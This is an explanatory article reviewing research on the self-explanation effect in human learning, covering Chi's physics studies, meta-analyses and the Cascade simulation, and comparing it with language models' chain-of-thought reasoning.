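# The Self-Explanation Effect in Human Learning and Its Lessons for Language Models' Reasoning

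## What are self-explanation and a model's chain of thought?

Self-explanation means explaining study material to oneself, especially by inferring what it leaves out. Learners who do this tend to learn more from the same material, which psychologists call the self-explanation effect. *Self-Explanations*, a 1989 study of physics students by Chi, Bassok and colleagues, started this line of research.

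Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also produce explanatory text before they answer, and developers now train some of them to do so at great length. On hard problems, the extra text usually improves the answers. Students and models may benefit from explaining in the same way. If they do, decades of research on people might help predict when a model's explanations will improve its answers and when they will make them worse.

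Self-explanation sometimes backfires in people. A learner looking for an explanation may settle on a neat rule and apply it to cases that are exceptions (overgeneralization). People who describe a face in words can become worse at recognising it afterwards (verbal overshadowing). People also learn some patterns without being able to state them, as children do with the grammar of their first language, and putting such knowledge into words may not help (implicit learning). People also tend to think they understand how a zip or a lock works better than they do, until they try to explain it (the illusion of explanatory depth). Whether any of this carries over to language models depends on what human self-explanation and a model's chain of thought have in common.

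### What counts as self-explanation

A self-explanation is an inference that a learner makes for their own use and that goes beyond what the material states. *The Self-Explanation Principle in Multimedia Learning* (Wylie and Chi, 2014) traces this to Chi's original definition, which covers inferences and justifications missing from a text or the steps of a solution. *Eliciting Self-Explanations Improves Understanding* (Chi, de Leeuw and colleagues, 1994) adds that the purpose of self-explaining is to help learners fit new information into what they already know.

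Worked examples, which are problems that come with a full solution for study, leave a lot of room for it. As Chi and colleagues point out, textbook solutions list the steps and rarely give the reasons for them. One of their specimens comes from a physics textbook. A block hangs from a string, and the top of that string is knotted to two others that run upwards at different angles. The student has to find how hard each string pulls. Early in the solution comes an instruction to treat the knot as "the body", meaning the object whose forces one adds up. Why the knot, and why not the block? The solution gives no reason. Here is how a student might deal with that one line:

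| Activity | What the student might say or hear |
|---|---|
| Self-explanation | "Why the knot? All three strings pull on it and it isn't moving, so the three pulls must cancel. If I took the block, I'd only have one of the strings." |
| Paraphrasing | "So the point where the strings meet is the object here." |
| Thinking aloud | "Knot... three strings... the body, okay... next line." |
| Explaining to someone else | "See where the strings join? In these problems you pick one thing and add up the forces on it. I picked the knot, because every string pulls on it." |
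| Receiving a teacher's explanation | The teacher says, "We take the knot because all three pulls act there," and the student listens. |

The paraphrase is correct but adds nothing to the line. The teacher's sentence contains the same reason as the self-explanation, but the student did not have to find it.

Thinking aloud is easier to confuse with self-explanation, since both can involve talking while working. It means saying one's thoughts as they come, without being asked to explain or justify them. Ericsson and Simon (1998), in *How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life*, illustrate it with mental multiplication. Someone working out 24 × 36 might say "carry the 2", then "fourteen", then "one forty four", and later "seven twenty". These are intermediate results (6 × 24 is 144 and 30 × 24 is 720), and a listener who did not know the problem could understand little of them.

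Unlike thinking aloud, explaining to a listener requires the speaker to unpack compressed thoughts into sentences, make clear what each word refers to, and correct whatever came out badly. Ericsson and Simon argue that these demands push people towards more orderly methods that are easier to communicate, and so change the sequence of their thoughts. In their view, thinking aloud leaves the sequence the same as it would have been in silence. Self-explanation needs no listener, but like explaining to someone else, it takes extra work to produce thoughts that would not otherwise have come up.

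Real studies don't always fit the table's categories. A student who is only thinking aloud may self-explain without being asked to. Researchers also ask for explanations in very different ways, which Wylie and Chi arrange on a scale. It runs from open-ended prompts, which ask learners to explain a sentence however they like, to menus, from which learners pick a reason or principle. Menus reduce wrong explanations, but choosing a ready-made reason differs from generating one, and research papers call both "self-explanation".

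### How a language model produces text

A language model, such as the one behind a chatbot, writes its answers one token at a time. A token is a word or a fragment of a word. The *Glossary* from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, gives an average of about 3.5 English characters per token. The model takes in a sequence of tokens and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, often with some randomness, and adds it to the end of the sequence. The model then runs again on the longer sequence, and the process repeats until it produces a token that marks the end.

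Two things determine those probabilities. One is the model's weights, the numbers (billions of them in large models) that fix how the program turns input into output. Developers set the weights during training. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model predicts the next token across a huge body of text, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to improve its predictions. Fine-tuning continues this on a smaller, more selective dataset, for example to turn a text predictor into a helpful assistant.

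The other is the context, which is all the text the model can currently draw on: instructions, documents, the conversation so far, and the part of the response it has already written. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares it to working memory. Anthropic's largest contexts hold a million tokens, roughly the length of *War and Peace*. A fact can therefore affect an answer because it influenced the weights during training or because it is in the context now.

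### Chain of thought, direct answering and reasoning models

A chain of thought is text that a language model writes between the question and its final answer. In direct answering, the model gives its answer without writing a chain of thought first.

Take a small example from Anthropic's *Thinking*, a page of technical documentation: what is the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462? With direct answering, the response has to begin at once with the number. With a chain of thought, the model first writes out Euclid's method, dividing again and again and keeping the remainder:

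- 1071 = 2 × 462 + 147
- 462 = 3 × 147 + 21
- 147 = 7 × 21 + 0

The answer is 21, the last remainder before zero. Once the model has written 147, that number is in its context, and it can use the number in the next division.

The mathematics is short. Call the question Q, the chain of thought R, and the tokens of the answer a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on. Following the notation of *Beyond Imitation* (2026), a paper on training models to reason, the probability of a whole answer A is a product with one factor for each token:

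P(A | Q, R) = P(a₁ | Q, R) × P(a₂ | Q, R, a₁) × P(a₃ | Q, R, a₁, a₂) × …

The bar means "given", and the formula for direct answering omits R. The same weights compute the probabilities in both cases, and the model produces the tokens of R by the same next-token procedure as the answer, with no separate component for reasoning. The programmer Armin Ronacher makes the same point about commercial products, where what companies present as a model's reasoning is ordinary text that special marker tokens separate from the answer so that software can send it elsewhere.

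This means a chain of thought doesn't fit neatly into the human categories. It can look like thinking aloud, with half-sentences and changes of direction, but each token becomes input to everything after it. Thinking aloud, if Ericsson and Simon are right, doesn't change the course of a person's thoughts. A chain of thought also isn't always self-explanation in the strict sense, because some of it only restates the question.

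At first, users got chains of thought by asking for them. *Turbo Connection* (2026) traces the practice to two 2022 papers, by Wei and colleagues and by Kojima and colleagues, which found that models do better when they generate extra text to "think step by step". Developers then began to train models to write chains of thought. They can fine-tune a model on written solutions that include the reasoning, or use reinforcement learning, which is now the most prominent approach. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a problem, a program checks the final answers, and training adjusts the weights to make the kind of text that led to correct answers more likely. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) recounts that the name "reasoning model" arose for models trained this way. A reasoning model writes a long chain of thought before it answers, which according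 to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, can range from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens per problem.

Some of the strongest models no longer let users turn reasoning off. Anthropic provides no way to do so on Claude Fable 5.2, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra rejects requests for no reasoning. Several of the two companies' cheaper models still let users turn it off. But a setting that permits reasoning does not guarantee that a model will reason. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) notes in the manual for its testing software that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models may skip reasoning on prompts that seem easy, even at high settings. Anyone who wants to compare answers with and without a chain of thought therefore has to choose a model that allows both, and check that it produced a chain of thought when it was supposed to. This is harder to check on Anthropic's current models, because outsiders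 see at most a summary of the reasoning, written by a different model.

### Lasting learning and help with the problem at hand

A student might explain a worked example on Monday and take a test on Friday that has new problems and doesn't include the example. Explaining the example can help on the test only if it has a lasting effect on the student's memory.

Psychologists distinguish learning from performance. Soderstrom and Bjork (2015), in *Learning Versus Performance*, define learning as relatively permanent change in knowledge or behaviour that supports long-term retention and transfer. Transfer is success on problems that differ from those studied. Performance is what an observer can measure during practice or right after it, and it goes up and down for temporary reasons. Either can improve without the other, so a good score at the end of a lesson is weak evidence of learning. *A systematic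 review and meta-analysis of selected motor learning principles in physiotherapy* describes the usual tests of learning, which are a retention test given hours or days later and a transfer test that asks the learner to adapt the skill to a new situation.

Studies of this kind usually report an effect size (g), which is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread within a group. For example, if students who self-explain average 65 points, the other students average 60, and the standard deviation is 10, then g is 0.5. If scores follow a bell curve, the average self-explainer then scores higher than about 69% of the other group.

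A chain of thought normally helps only with the answer that follows it. In the formula above, R changes from one question to the next while the weights stay the same. After working out the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462, the model is no better at finding common divisors than it was before. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan and Taylor, 2026) describes how an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks) that solves a difficult request today starts from zero when the same request comes back tomorrow.

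Developers can preserve a model's reasoning or its results in several ways. Within one conversation, some systems keep earlier reasoning in the context, where it can help with a follow-up question. Tablan and Taylor's method stores lessons from past episodes as written rules outside the model and gives the model the relevant ones when a new request arrives. Developers can also train a model on chains of thought, which changes its weights. A few research methods keep updating the weights after release; *In-Cell Learning* (2026) describes one that writes new facts into the weights of a model already in use. All of these methods require extra engineering, whereas people ordinarily retain some trace of what they have thought about.

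When a chain of thought raises a model's score, it improves performance in Soderstrom and Bjork's sense. The self-explanation effect concerns learning, so a higher score alone does not show that a model has a self-explanation effect.

### Three occasions for explaining

Much confusion goes away once it is clear when the explaining happens.

In the classic setting for self-explanation, a student explains material while studying it, before seeing any test questions. The closest counterpart in a model is training on text that contains explanations, because this leaves a lasting change in the weights. A looser counterpart is a prompt that includes a few worked examples with their reasoning, which the model can use only while they remain in the context.

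A chain of thought corresponds to explaining while solving, when a student has a problem in front of them and writes out steps on the way to an answer. For people, this occasion overlaps with the previous one, because they often learn from reasoning through a problem. For models the two are separate, and whether anything lasts depends on whether a developer later trains on the text. Reinforcement learning combines them, because the model writes its reasoning while solving a problem and successful attempts then shape its weights.

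Finally, a teacher may ask "How did you get that?" after a student has answered, and the student then justifies the answer. A user can ask a model the same thing, and the model will write its explanation with its answer already in the context. An explanation given after the answer cannot have helped to produce it, though a student may still learn something from giving one. Such explanations also raise the question of faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reports what actually produced the answer. A student may remember how they reached the answer, or may make up a plausible account on the spot. Likewise, a model's explanation may fit the answer well without describing the computation that produced it. A chain of thought written before the answer can also be unfaithful, since it can leave out something the answer depended on.

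## How strong is the evidence that explaining to oneself improves learning?

Learners prompted to explain material to themselves usually do better on a later test than learners who simply study it. Whether explaining works better than other uses of the same time is much less certain. Nearly all of this evidence, starting with a study of eight people, concerns people who explain while they study.

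### Eight physics students

In 1989, Chi and colleagues paid eight people who had never taken a college physics course to learn mechanics from a university textbook. Each spent 8 to 29 hours in the laboratory over several weeks. They studied the background chapters until they could answer questions on them correctly, then read the chapter on forces and studied its three worked examples. The researchers invited them to say what they understood after each line of the examples and recorded their comments, though the students often said nothing. Finally, the students solved 19 problems, 12 similar to the examples and 7 from the end of the chapter.

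The researchers waited until then to divide the students into two groups of four by score. The better solvers averaged 82% and the weaker solvers 46%. The researchers then went back to the recordings and counted explanations that justified a step, for example by giving the reason for it or saying what an equation meant. The better solvers had given about 15 of these per example and the weaker solvers about 3.

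While studying an example, the better solvers produced 142 lines of transcript and the weaker ones 21. This was not because the better solvers were more talkative in general, since the two groups spoke about equally while solving problems (141 and 122 lines per problem). Both groups also started with a similar grasp of Newton's laws. Before studying the examples, they could state an average of 5.5 of the 12 components into which the researchers had divided the three laws. While explaining, the better solvers brought up 3 more, and the weaker solvers added almost none.

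The better solvers also said more often that they did not understand something, about nine times per example compared with about once for the weaker solvers. The instruction to treat the knot as "the body" puzzled three of the four better solvers and none of the weaker ones. The better solvers asked more specific questions. One wondered whether there would be acceleration due to gravity, while a weaker student asked only what to do. When the better solvers noticed they were confused, they went on to give an explanation 85% of the time.

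Chi and colleagues conclude that the weaker students were worse at noticing what they had failed to understand. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. The researchers did not check whether a student who said "okay" had understood that line, but inferred this from the student's later mistakes.

This result doesn't show that explaining improves learning, because the researchers did not decide who explained. Explaining may have raised the scores, but students with more ability, more interest or better school physics might both explain more and score higher, without one causing the other. Students who already understood an example could also have had more to say about it. The better solvers also spent longer on each example, 13 minutes against 7.4, which could account for some of the difference in scores.

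The study was also small. Among its eight students, the correlation between physics explanations and success on the 12 similar problems was 0.76, where 1 would be a perfect match, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1 to 0.95. By 1994, other researchers had found similar correlations among people learning programming, electromagnetism and algebra. The original result is therefore unlikely to be a fluke, but correlations alone cannot show whether explaining improves learning.

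### Asking pupils to explain

To test whether explaining causes learning, researchers have to prompt some people to explain and compare them with people who aren't prompted. Chi and colleagues did this in 1994 with 24 eighth-graders (aged about 13 or 14) and a 101-sentence textbook passage on the human circulatory system. Fourteen explained each sentence after reading it, and the other ten read the passage twice without being prompted to explain.

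The test questions ranged from recalling facts stated in the passage to making new inferences. One harder question asked why the vein from the lungs to the heart has no valve. The passage explains that valves stop blood from flowing backwards and mentions this vein, but doesn't discuss the role of valves there. A pupil has to work out that the lungs are close to the heart, so the blood still has enough pressure to keep moving forwards.

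The prompted pupils gained 32 percentage points between the test before reading and the test afterwards, and the others gained 22. On the two hardest types of question, the prompted pupils gained 22.6 points and the others 12.5. The prompted group had slightly higher scores on a school achievement test, but its advantage remained when the researchers adjusted for this difference. Among the prompted pupils, those with the highest and lowest achievement scores gained about the same amount.

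This is much better evidence than the 1989 study, but the difference in study time between the groups is a major weakness. The researchers had the control group read the passage twice to make study times roughly equal, but the prompted pupils took 2 hours 5 minutes on average and the control group 1 hour 6 minutes. Bisra (2020) points out in *Inducing self-explanation* that pupils who needed longer also came back for another session, and spreading study over several sessions is known to help memory by itself.

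The prompts may also have drawn pupils' attention to what the test would cover. At 22 places in the passage, the researchers asked the prompted group what a part of the circulatory system was for. Many of the hard test questions depended on knowing these functions, and the control group never got the prompts.

Within the prompted group, the four pupils who explained most gained 33 points on the hard questions, and the four who explained least gained 17. These pupils chose how much to explain, as the physics students had, so we can't conclude that explaining more caused the larger gain.

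### What the meta-analyses add

Bisra and four colleagues published the broadest meta-analysis of self-explanation in 2018, and Bisra's thesis presents it in full. A meta-analysis averages the effect sizes from many studies, giving more weight to the more precise ones. This one covers 69 comparisons with 5,917 participants. Each compared learners who were prompted or instructed to self-explain with learners who were not.

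The average effect was g = 0.55, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.45 to 0.65. If scores follow a bell curve, the average learner in the self-explanation groups did better than about 71% of the comparison groups. This is a substantial benefit for such a simple intervention. But the results varied a lot, and chance accounts for only about a third of the variation. Bisra therefore compared different kinds of study:

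| Kind of study | Average g | Number of studies |
|---|---|---|
| **Comparison group** | | |
| No extra explanation or activity | 0.67 | 41 |
| Received a ready-made explanation | 0.35 | 6 |
| Used another study technique | 0.30 | 7 |
| **Task** | | |
| Studying a text | 0.79 | 14 |
| Solving problems | 0.48 | 20 |
| Studying worked examples | 0.36 | 8 |
| **What the prompt asked for** | | |
| The meaning of a concept | 0.87 | 13 |
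| An explanation of a part of the material, such as a paragraph | 0.68 | 12 |
| Reasons for a choice or decision | 0.42 | 20 |
| Comments on one's own planning or performance | 0.19 | 3 |
| **Study time** | | |
| Longer for the self-explanation group | 0.72 | 16 |
| No detectable difference | 0.41 | 5 |

The benefit of self-explanation appears about twice as large when the comparison group does no extra activity as when it gets a ready-made explanation or uses another technique. According to Bisra's tests, this difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The differences between tasks could be due to chance. Among the types of prompt in the table, the only clear difference is between prompts that ask about concepts and prompts that ask learners to comment on their own planning or performance.

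Studies that found no effect may also have gone unpublished. Bisra calculates that it would take 274 such studies to bring the average below 0.1, so selective publication is unlikely to explain the whole effect. But a modest number of missing studies could still mean that 0.55 is too high.

A 2017 meta-analysis limited to mathematics found smaller average benefits. On immediate tests, self-explanation prompts improved learners' grasp of concepts by 0.33 standard deviations, their use of procedures by 0.28, and transfer by 0.46. Only nine experiments tested learners again after a delay, which ranged from a week to a month. Most of the benefit for transfer remained, at 0.32, but the effects on procedures (0.13) and concepts (−0.05) were not distinguishable from zero.

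These delayed results matter because learning, as Soderstrom and Bjork define it, has to last, but most of the mathematics experiments tested learners on the same day. Evidence from real classrooms is also thin. The meta-analysis found seven classroom experiments, four using computer tutoring systems and three in college courses. They are weak evidence of what would happen in an ordinary school lesson.

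*A Meta-analysis of the Worked Examples Effect on Mathematics Performance* casts some doubt on the value of self-explanation when studying worked examples, the setting where the research began. Worked examples had a medium-sized benefit overall, but a smaller one when researchers added self-explanation prompts. This does not show that the prompts did harm, because studies with prompts may differ from those without them in other ways, such as the difficulty of the material. Bisra's eight worked-example studies are a fairer test because they compared learners with and without prompts within the same experiment, and learners did better with prompts. However, the effect in those studies, 0.36, is the lowest for any of the three main tasks.

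### More time, or more practice?

Learners who self-explain often take about twice as long as those who only work through the problems, according to *Is self-explanation worth the time?* (McEldoon, Durkin and Rittle-Johnson, 2012). In most experiments both groups do the same number of problems, so the explainers also get more time to think about the material. If they hadn't been asked to explain, they would probably have used that time for something else, such as more problems.

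McEldoon and colleagues tested this directly with 69 children aged 7 to 10 who were learning to solve problems like 3 + 4 + 8 = __ + 8. Many children get these wrong because they take the equals sign to mean "add everything up". All the children first learned a correct method. One group then solved six problems. A second group solved the same six and, after each one, looked at a right and a wrong answer from two imaginary pupils and explained how each pupil had got the answer and why it was right or wrong. A third group solved twelve problems without being asked to explain anything.

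The explainers took 14.3 minutes on average, compared with 12.0 minutes for the children given twelve problems and 6.3 for those given six. The researchers tested everyone straight away and again about two weeks later.

The explainers understood more and solved more than the children who did six problems, but they had only a slight advantage over those who did twelve. That advantage was in judging whether an equation like 8 = 3 + 5 makes sense and in adapting the method to new kinds of problem. Both differences fell just short of statistical significance, but with 21 children in one group and 31 in the other, the experiment could easily have missed a small benefit.

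More encouragingly, self-explanation still had a benefit of 0.41 in the five studies in Bisra's meta-analysis with no detectable difference in study time. This evidence is not very secure, because the five studies had only 291 participants in total, and in groups that small, one group can spend noticeably longer without the difference being detectable. Another 47 studies did not report the time for each group. In the mathematics meta-analysis, too, controlling for time made no reliable difference to the effect, although the estimates were imprecise.

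Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Practice Less, Explain More*, gave 92 adults exactly one hour of online calculus practice. One group only solved problems, another also chose an explanation from a menu after each problem, and a third wrote one after each problem and got feedback on it from a language model. On average, the first group completed 59 problems, the menu group 44 and the writers 17.

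All three groups improved, and their final scores did not differ reliably. The people who only practised gained 9.4 percentage points, and the writers gained 9.3. The writers therefore learned about as much in the hour as the people who only practised, while working on fewer than a third as many problems.

The writers did better only at explaining their reasoning on test problems that left out a fact needed for the answer, where they scored about 12 points higher on the researchers' scale. They were not reliably better at choosing the correct answer to these problems, "not enough information". A language model graded the test explanations, and the writers had just spent an hour writing explanations for a language model to grade. They may have understood more, or they may have become better at writing what such a grader rewards. Chen and colleagues also note that the writers got much more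 feedback than the others, including a model explanation after two failed attempts, so the trial does not isolate the effect of self-explanation.

Part of the benefit of self-explanation in the older studies probably came from the extra time it took. When the comparison group spends that time on practice, the two groups learn about the same amount, though explaining may have a small advantage on unfamiliar problems. This finding is still useful to teachers who have only a few good problems to set.

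### The explanation, or the act of producing it?

A student who explains a worked example ends up with information that was not on the page. Self-explanation may improve learning only because the student gains this information, an idea psychologists call the coverage hypothesis. If it is right, students should learn just as much when a teacher or textbook gives them the explanation. They might even learn more, because a ready-made explanation is complete and correct.

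In Bisra's meta-analysis, six studies compared self-explaining with being given an explanation, and self-explaining had the advantage, with an average effect size of 0.35. This counts against the pure form of the coverage hypothesis, which says that self-explanation helps only by adding information. The average advantage is larger, at 0.67, over learners who got no extra explanation, which suggests that the information also helps. We can't tell how much by subtracting one average from the other, because they come from different studies.

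Experiments comparing self-explanation with provided explanations have had mixed results. In one that Bisra describes, learners who received explanations matched self-explainers on retention and transfer and did better on inferences. In another, self-explainers did better than learners who only filled in small gaps in an explanation. A third found self-explaining and receiving an explanation equally effective, though learners did best when they compared their own explanation with a ready-made one. The few studies in mathematics have mostly found no difference.

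The 1994 study suggests that an explanation may help even when it is wrong. The pupils who explained most made an average of 87 inferences each, about 26 of them wrong, and still learned the most. Perhaps a wrong inference gives the learner something to correct when a later sentence contradicts it. But explaining can also lead learners to adopt a wrong rule and keep it, so mistakes still need attention.

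There is reasonable but modest evidence that people learn more from producing an explanation than from being given one. It comes from a handful of studies with fewer than 600 people in total.

### Facts and connections

Trials from 2025 and 2026 help show what kind of learning benefits from self-explanation. *No Causal Self‐Explanation Effect for Factual Knowledge* (2026) reports an experiment with 208 people, far more than in most earlier studies. The researchers preregistered it, meaning they published their plan in advance. Participants learned made-up facts by either explaining them to themselves or rereading them, then took a test immediately or two weeks later. Self-explanation had no advantage over rereading at either time.

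In this experiment, the number of inferences in people's correct self-explanations predicted their scores, while the number of paraphrases did not. The 1989 physics study found a similar pattern. But self-explaining had no effect here compared with rereading, so people who make more inferences can score higher even when asking people to explain does not raise the average score. The correlations from the early studies therefore deserve less weight.

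Facts may be a poor test of self-explanation's benefits, because there is little to infer about why an arbitrary fact is true. Self-explanation should help more when learners have to connect pieces of information. *Some Assembly Required* (Motz, Chinni and colleagues, 2025) compared it with self-testing, in which learners practise recalling the material from memory. The self-testers remembered more individual facts than the self-explainers but were significantly worse at connecting them.

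A longer paper with the same main title, *Some Assembly Required*, reports similar results from two experiments, with 254 and 68 participants. The smaller one was preregistered and tested people at least a day later. Self-testing again helped people recall facts but didn't help them connect those facts. Self-testing is a demanding comparison because it is one of the better-supported ways to memorise. A student who needs both the facts and the connections would have reason to use both methods.

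### When the benefit is best supported

The evidence is strongest when learners have to work something out from the material, such as when they read about a system with interacting parts or apply a method to a new kind of problem. Rittle-Johnson (2006), in *Promoting Transfer*, taught 85 children aged 8 to 11 the same kind of equals-sign problem that McEldoon and colleagues used later. Some children received a method and others had to invent one. Self-explanation improved transfer in both groups, and the improvement remained two weeks later. But the explainers solved the same number of problems as the others as well as explaining, so the experiment does not rule out an effect of extra time.

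The prompt matters too, although research gives only rough guidance on how to write one. Asking learners what a concept means seems to work better than asking how their studying is going. Clearing House Unterricht's *Self-explanation as a learning strategy* (2023), a summary for teachers, lists effect sizes of 0.90 for fill-in-the-blank prompts and 0.24 for multiple-choice prompts, but each figure comes from only two studies, so the difference is weak evidence that fill-in-the-blank prompts work better.

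It is also unclear how specific a prompt should be. Bisra tested this in an online experiment with 126 people who read short passages. Some got general prompts to explain what they had read, some got prompts about particular content, and some got none. The people with general prompts did best on short-answer questions, but no group recalled more of the passage than another. General prompts may let learners work on whatever they find unclear. In the meta-analysis, however, the effects of general and specific prompts did not differ reliably.

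Many learners explain poorly without help. In McEldoon and colleagues' study, only 6% of the children's answers to "why" questions mentioned that the two sides of an equation have to be equal. Most just described the steps. Researchers can support, or "scaffold", learners by training them beforehand or giving them part of the explanation to complete. In the mathematics meta-analysis, scaffolding made self-explanation considerably more effective for understanding concepts, but had no reliable effect on procedures or transfer. Support can also be too limited to help. In the calculus trial, choosing explanations from a menu did not improve scores.

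Self-explanation also helps more when learners explain something correct. Three experiments compared children who explained a correct answer with children who explained their own reasoning before finding out whether it was right. In all three, the children who explained correct answers became better at solving the problems. In one of them, five-year-olds who explained their own answers did no better than children who explained nothing. Their answers were often wrong, so they spent the time finding reasons for mistakes.

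## How does explaining produce knowledge that the learner did not have?

A student studying alone explains a worked example line by line and can then solve problems she could not solve an hour earlier. Nobody has corrected her or told her anything, and the text has not changed. If she explained the example using only what she already knew, how did she learn something new?

Lombrozo (2024), in *Learning by thinking in natural and artificial minds*, calls it a paradox that explaining can give learners knowledge they did not have. The same paradox arises when scientists learn from thought experiments, when drivers picture their way around an obstacle and, in Lombrozo's view, when language models reach better answers by writing out steps.

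### Knowledge in an unusable form

Lombrozo argues that people often have knowledge in a form they can't use yet. For example, someone may know that today is Wednesday and that a certain car park is off limits on Wednesdays, but still drive there. They have to put the two facts together before they can decide to park elsewhere, allow ten minutes for the walk or warn a colleague.

Other conclusions take more work. Suppose that everyone loves anyone who loves someone, and that Sarah loves Taylor Swift. These two premises imply that Donald Trump loves Kamala Harris, though few people see this at a glance. Sarah loves someone, so everyone loves Sarah, including Harris. Harris therefore loves someone too, so everyone loves Harris, including Trump.

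In both cases the thinker combines statements. Thinking can also change the form of a single piece of knowledge, which Lombrozo compares to rewriting a Roman numeral in Arabic digits. XLVII and 47 are the same number, but the last digit of 47 shows that it is odd, and the usual methods of adding and multiplying work only on Arabic digits.

Some knowledge starts out as a habit rather than a statement. Lombrozo describes a child who looks inside a shoe before putting it on, perhaps only because a parent does. When someone asks why, the child suggests that there might be spiders. If that is why people there check their shoes, the child has learned something true. The habit already protected the child from spiders, but now the child can also reason about them, and might think of checking a sleeping bag.

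People don't work out most of the consequences of their beliefs because the consequences are endless, time is limited, and they don't know which ones they will need. It makes sense to work them out when the need arises.

It is harder to say why the results should be true. Valid reasoning from true premises guarantees a true conclusion, but a plausible explanation can still be false. Lombrozo argues that evolution and experience have shaped the way people explain things, so their explanations should be at least somewhat reliable. That may be right in general, but it doesn't explain how a student who knows half the physics arrives at the correct rule for the other half. We also need an account of what happens as the student works through each line of an example.

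### A program that explains worked examples

*A Model of the Self-Explanation Effect* (VanLehn, Jones and Chi, 1992) describes Cascade, a program written to simulate the eight physics students of the 1989 study. Cascade works with explicit rules, starting from a set its programmers wrote by hand, so they could list every rule it had at the start and every rule it had added by the end.

VanLehn and colleagues first worked out what a student needs to know, and found that 62 physics rules were enough to solve 23 of the problems. Two judges then looked for each rule in the part of the chapter before the worked examples, and found only 29. One missing rule was that a surface pushes at right angles on a block sliding along it. The textbook was in its third edition, and the researchers think most science textbooks leave out about as much.

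More than half of the necessary rules were not in the text. Cascade began with the 29 rules that were in the text. It also had 44 looser rules, which it could use only when it got stuck. Some were common sense, such as that a stretched spring pulls. Others were rough guesses about what is usually true, such as that a part has the same properties as the whole.

### Explaining a minus sign

In the example about the knot, string A runs up to the left at 30° to the horizontal and string B up to the right at 45°. To use the fact that the three pulls on the knot cancel, the solution splits each pull into a horizontal and a vertical part. For the horizontal part of A's pull, it gives this line:

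Fₐₓ = −Fₐ cos 30°

Here Fₐ is the strength of the pull. One student could follow everything except the minus sign. She looked through a table of trigonometric formulas, then checked whether the cosine of 30° was negative (it is about 0.87). Finally she realized that the horizontal part of the pull points left, which is the negative direction.

A program that doesn't know the rule for the sign would deal with the line like this:

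1. It finds a general equation in its memory that fits the line. The part of a force along an axis equals a sign, times the strength of the force, times a trigonometric function of the angle.
2. It tries to prove that each piece of the printed line is right. It can show that the strength is Fₐ and that the function is cos 30°. It has no rule that gives the sign, so it reaches what VanLehn and colleagues call an impasse.
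3. It goes back and looks for another way to derive the line, in case it took a wrong turn. There isn't one, so it returns to the impasse and concludes that it lacks a rule.
4. It tries its looser rules. One of them says that if one property of a thing has a certain sign, another property of the same thing has that sign too. Cascade looks for something negative about this force and finds that the force lies nearest the negative half of the horizontal axis. That would account for the minus sign.
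5. It keeps a narrower version of the rule, which says that the horizontal part of a force has the same sign as the half of the axis nearest to the force. The new rule mentions no particular knot or string, so Cascade can use it on other problems.

The loose rule in step 4 is false in general, because a ball on its way up accelerates downward. The narrow rule in step 5 is correct physics, and Cascade keeps it only if it can then use it to derive the whole line. A bad guess would usually fail that test, because the line is known to be right.

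This resolves part of the paradox. The student had no teacher, but the printed solution contained information that she could get only by trying to derive it. Seeing that the sign was negative let her notice that she couldn't explain why and then check her guess. A student who reads the same line and moves on doesn't get this information.

It may also be part of why children learned more from explaining correct answers than from explaining their own. A child who explains a wrong answer has nothing reliable to test the explanation against, and a guess that fits the wrong answer is likely to be wrong too.

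VanLehn and colleagues needed a different method to handle the instruction to treat the knot as "the body". None of the eight students could explain that choice, and the researchers doubt that beginners could derive it even from loose rules. Experts often make a tentative choice and change it if it doesn't work out. Cascade simply accepts the instruction and stores roughly the rule "in problems like this one, choose whatever corresponds to the knot". The students seem to have done the same. When they later met problems with three strings tied together, they all looked back at the example and chose the knot.

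### What the program stores

As Cascade derives each line of an example, it also records which rule gave the value of each quantity. When it later needs a similar quantity in a new problem, it matches the objects in the problem to those in the example, looks up the rule that worked there, and tries that rule first. This helps because several rules often seem to apply at once, and most of them do not lead to a solution.

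A student who didn't explain the examples has no derivations to look up. Instead, she can search the example for a line that mentions the right kind of quantity, such as a tension, and copy its equation. Students did this a lot and often said they hated it. Cascade can copy lines too, but it learns no rules from doing so.

VanLehn and colleagues ran the program four times on the same 23 problems, switching off different parts:

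| Run | Explains the examples | Uses stored derivations | Can copy lines | Rules learned from examples | Rules learned from problems | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 8 | 15, all correct | 23 |
| 2 | No | None to use | Yes | 0 | 3, all correct | 9 |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | 8 | 10, of which 4 wrong | 19 |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | 8 | 9, of which 3 wrong | 21 |

With all its features turned on, the program learned 23 rules and solved every problem. Without self-explanation, it learned 3 rules and solved 9 problems. It answered 6 others incorrectly, and on the remaining 8 it found no solution or was still searching when the programmers stopped it after 20 minutes.

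Explaining the examples made Cascade better at learning from the problems that came afterwards. It learned only 8 of the 20 extra rules while explaining the examples, though its programmers had expected it to learn all of them then. Those 8 rules enabled it to learn another 3 while solving the problems. It learned the remaining 9 while solving the problems too, but only when it could use its stored derivations.

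A learner who gets stuck while explaining an example is probably missing a rule, because the example's printed lines keep her on a correct path. A problem has no such lines, so she may get stuck because she made a mistake earlier. In that case, any rule she invents to continue will probably be false. The stored derivations kept Cascade on a correct path until it got stuck where a rule really was missing. In the two runs without them, it learned false rules.

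An early comparison of two students on one problem fits this. The better solver got stuck 7 times and seemed to learn something correct 6 of those times. The weaker solver got stuck 30 times and often formed a false belief. If this is typical, telling a struggling student to do more problems may be poor advice until she has understood a few examples.

Cascade also suggests why a ready-made explanation might help a student less than their own. A student who simply receives the eight missing rules from a teacher is roughly like the program in runs 3 and 4, which had the rules but couldn't look up how it had used them. In those runs it did far better than when it explained nothing and a little worse than when everything was turned on. The comparison is loose, since a good teacher also shows how to use the rules, but the results fall in the same order in the meta-analysis of human studies.

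### How far to trust the simulation

A program that reproduces what people did shows that its method could produce their behaviour, but people may still use a different method. The programmers also wrote a new loose rule whenever Cascade got stuck and none of its existing ones worked, so its perfect score in the first run is not very impressive. The result about learning from problems is more interesting because nobody had planned it.

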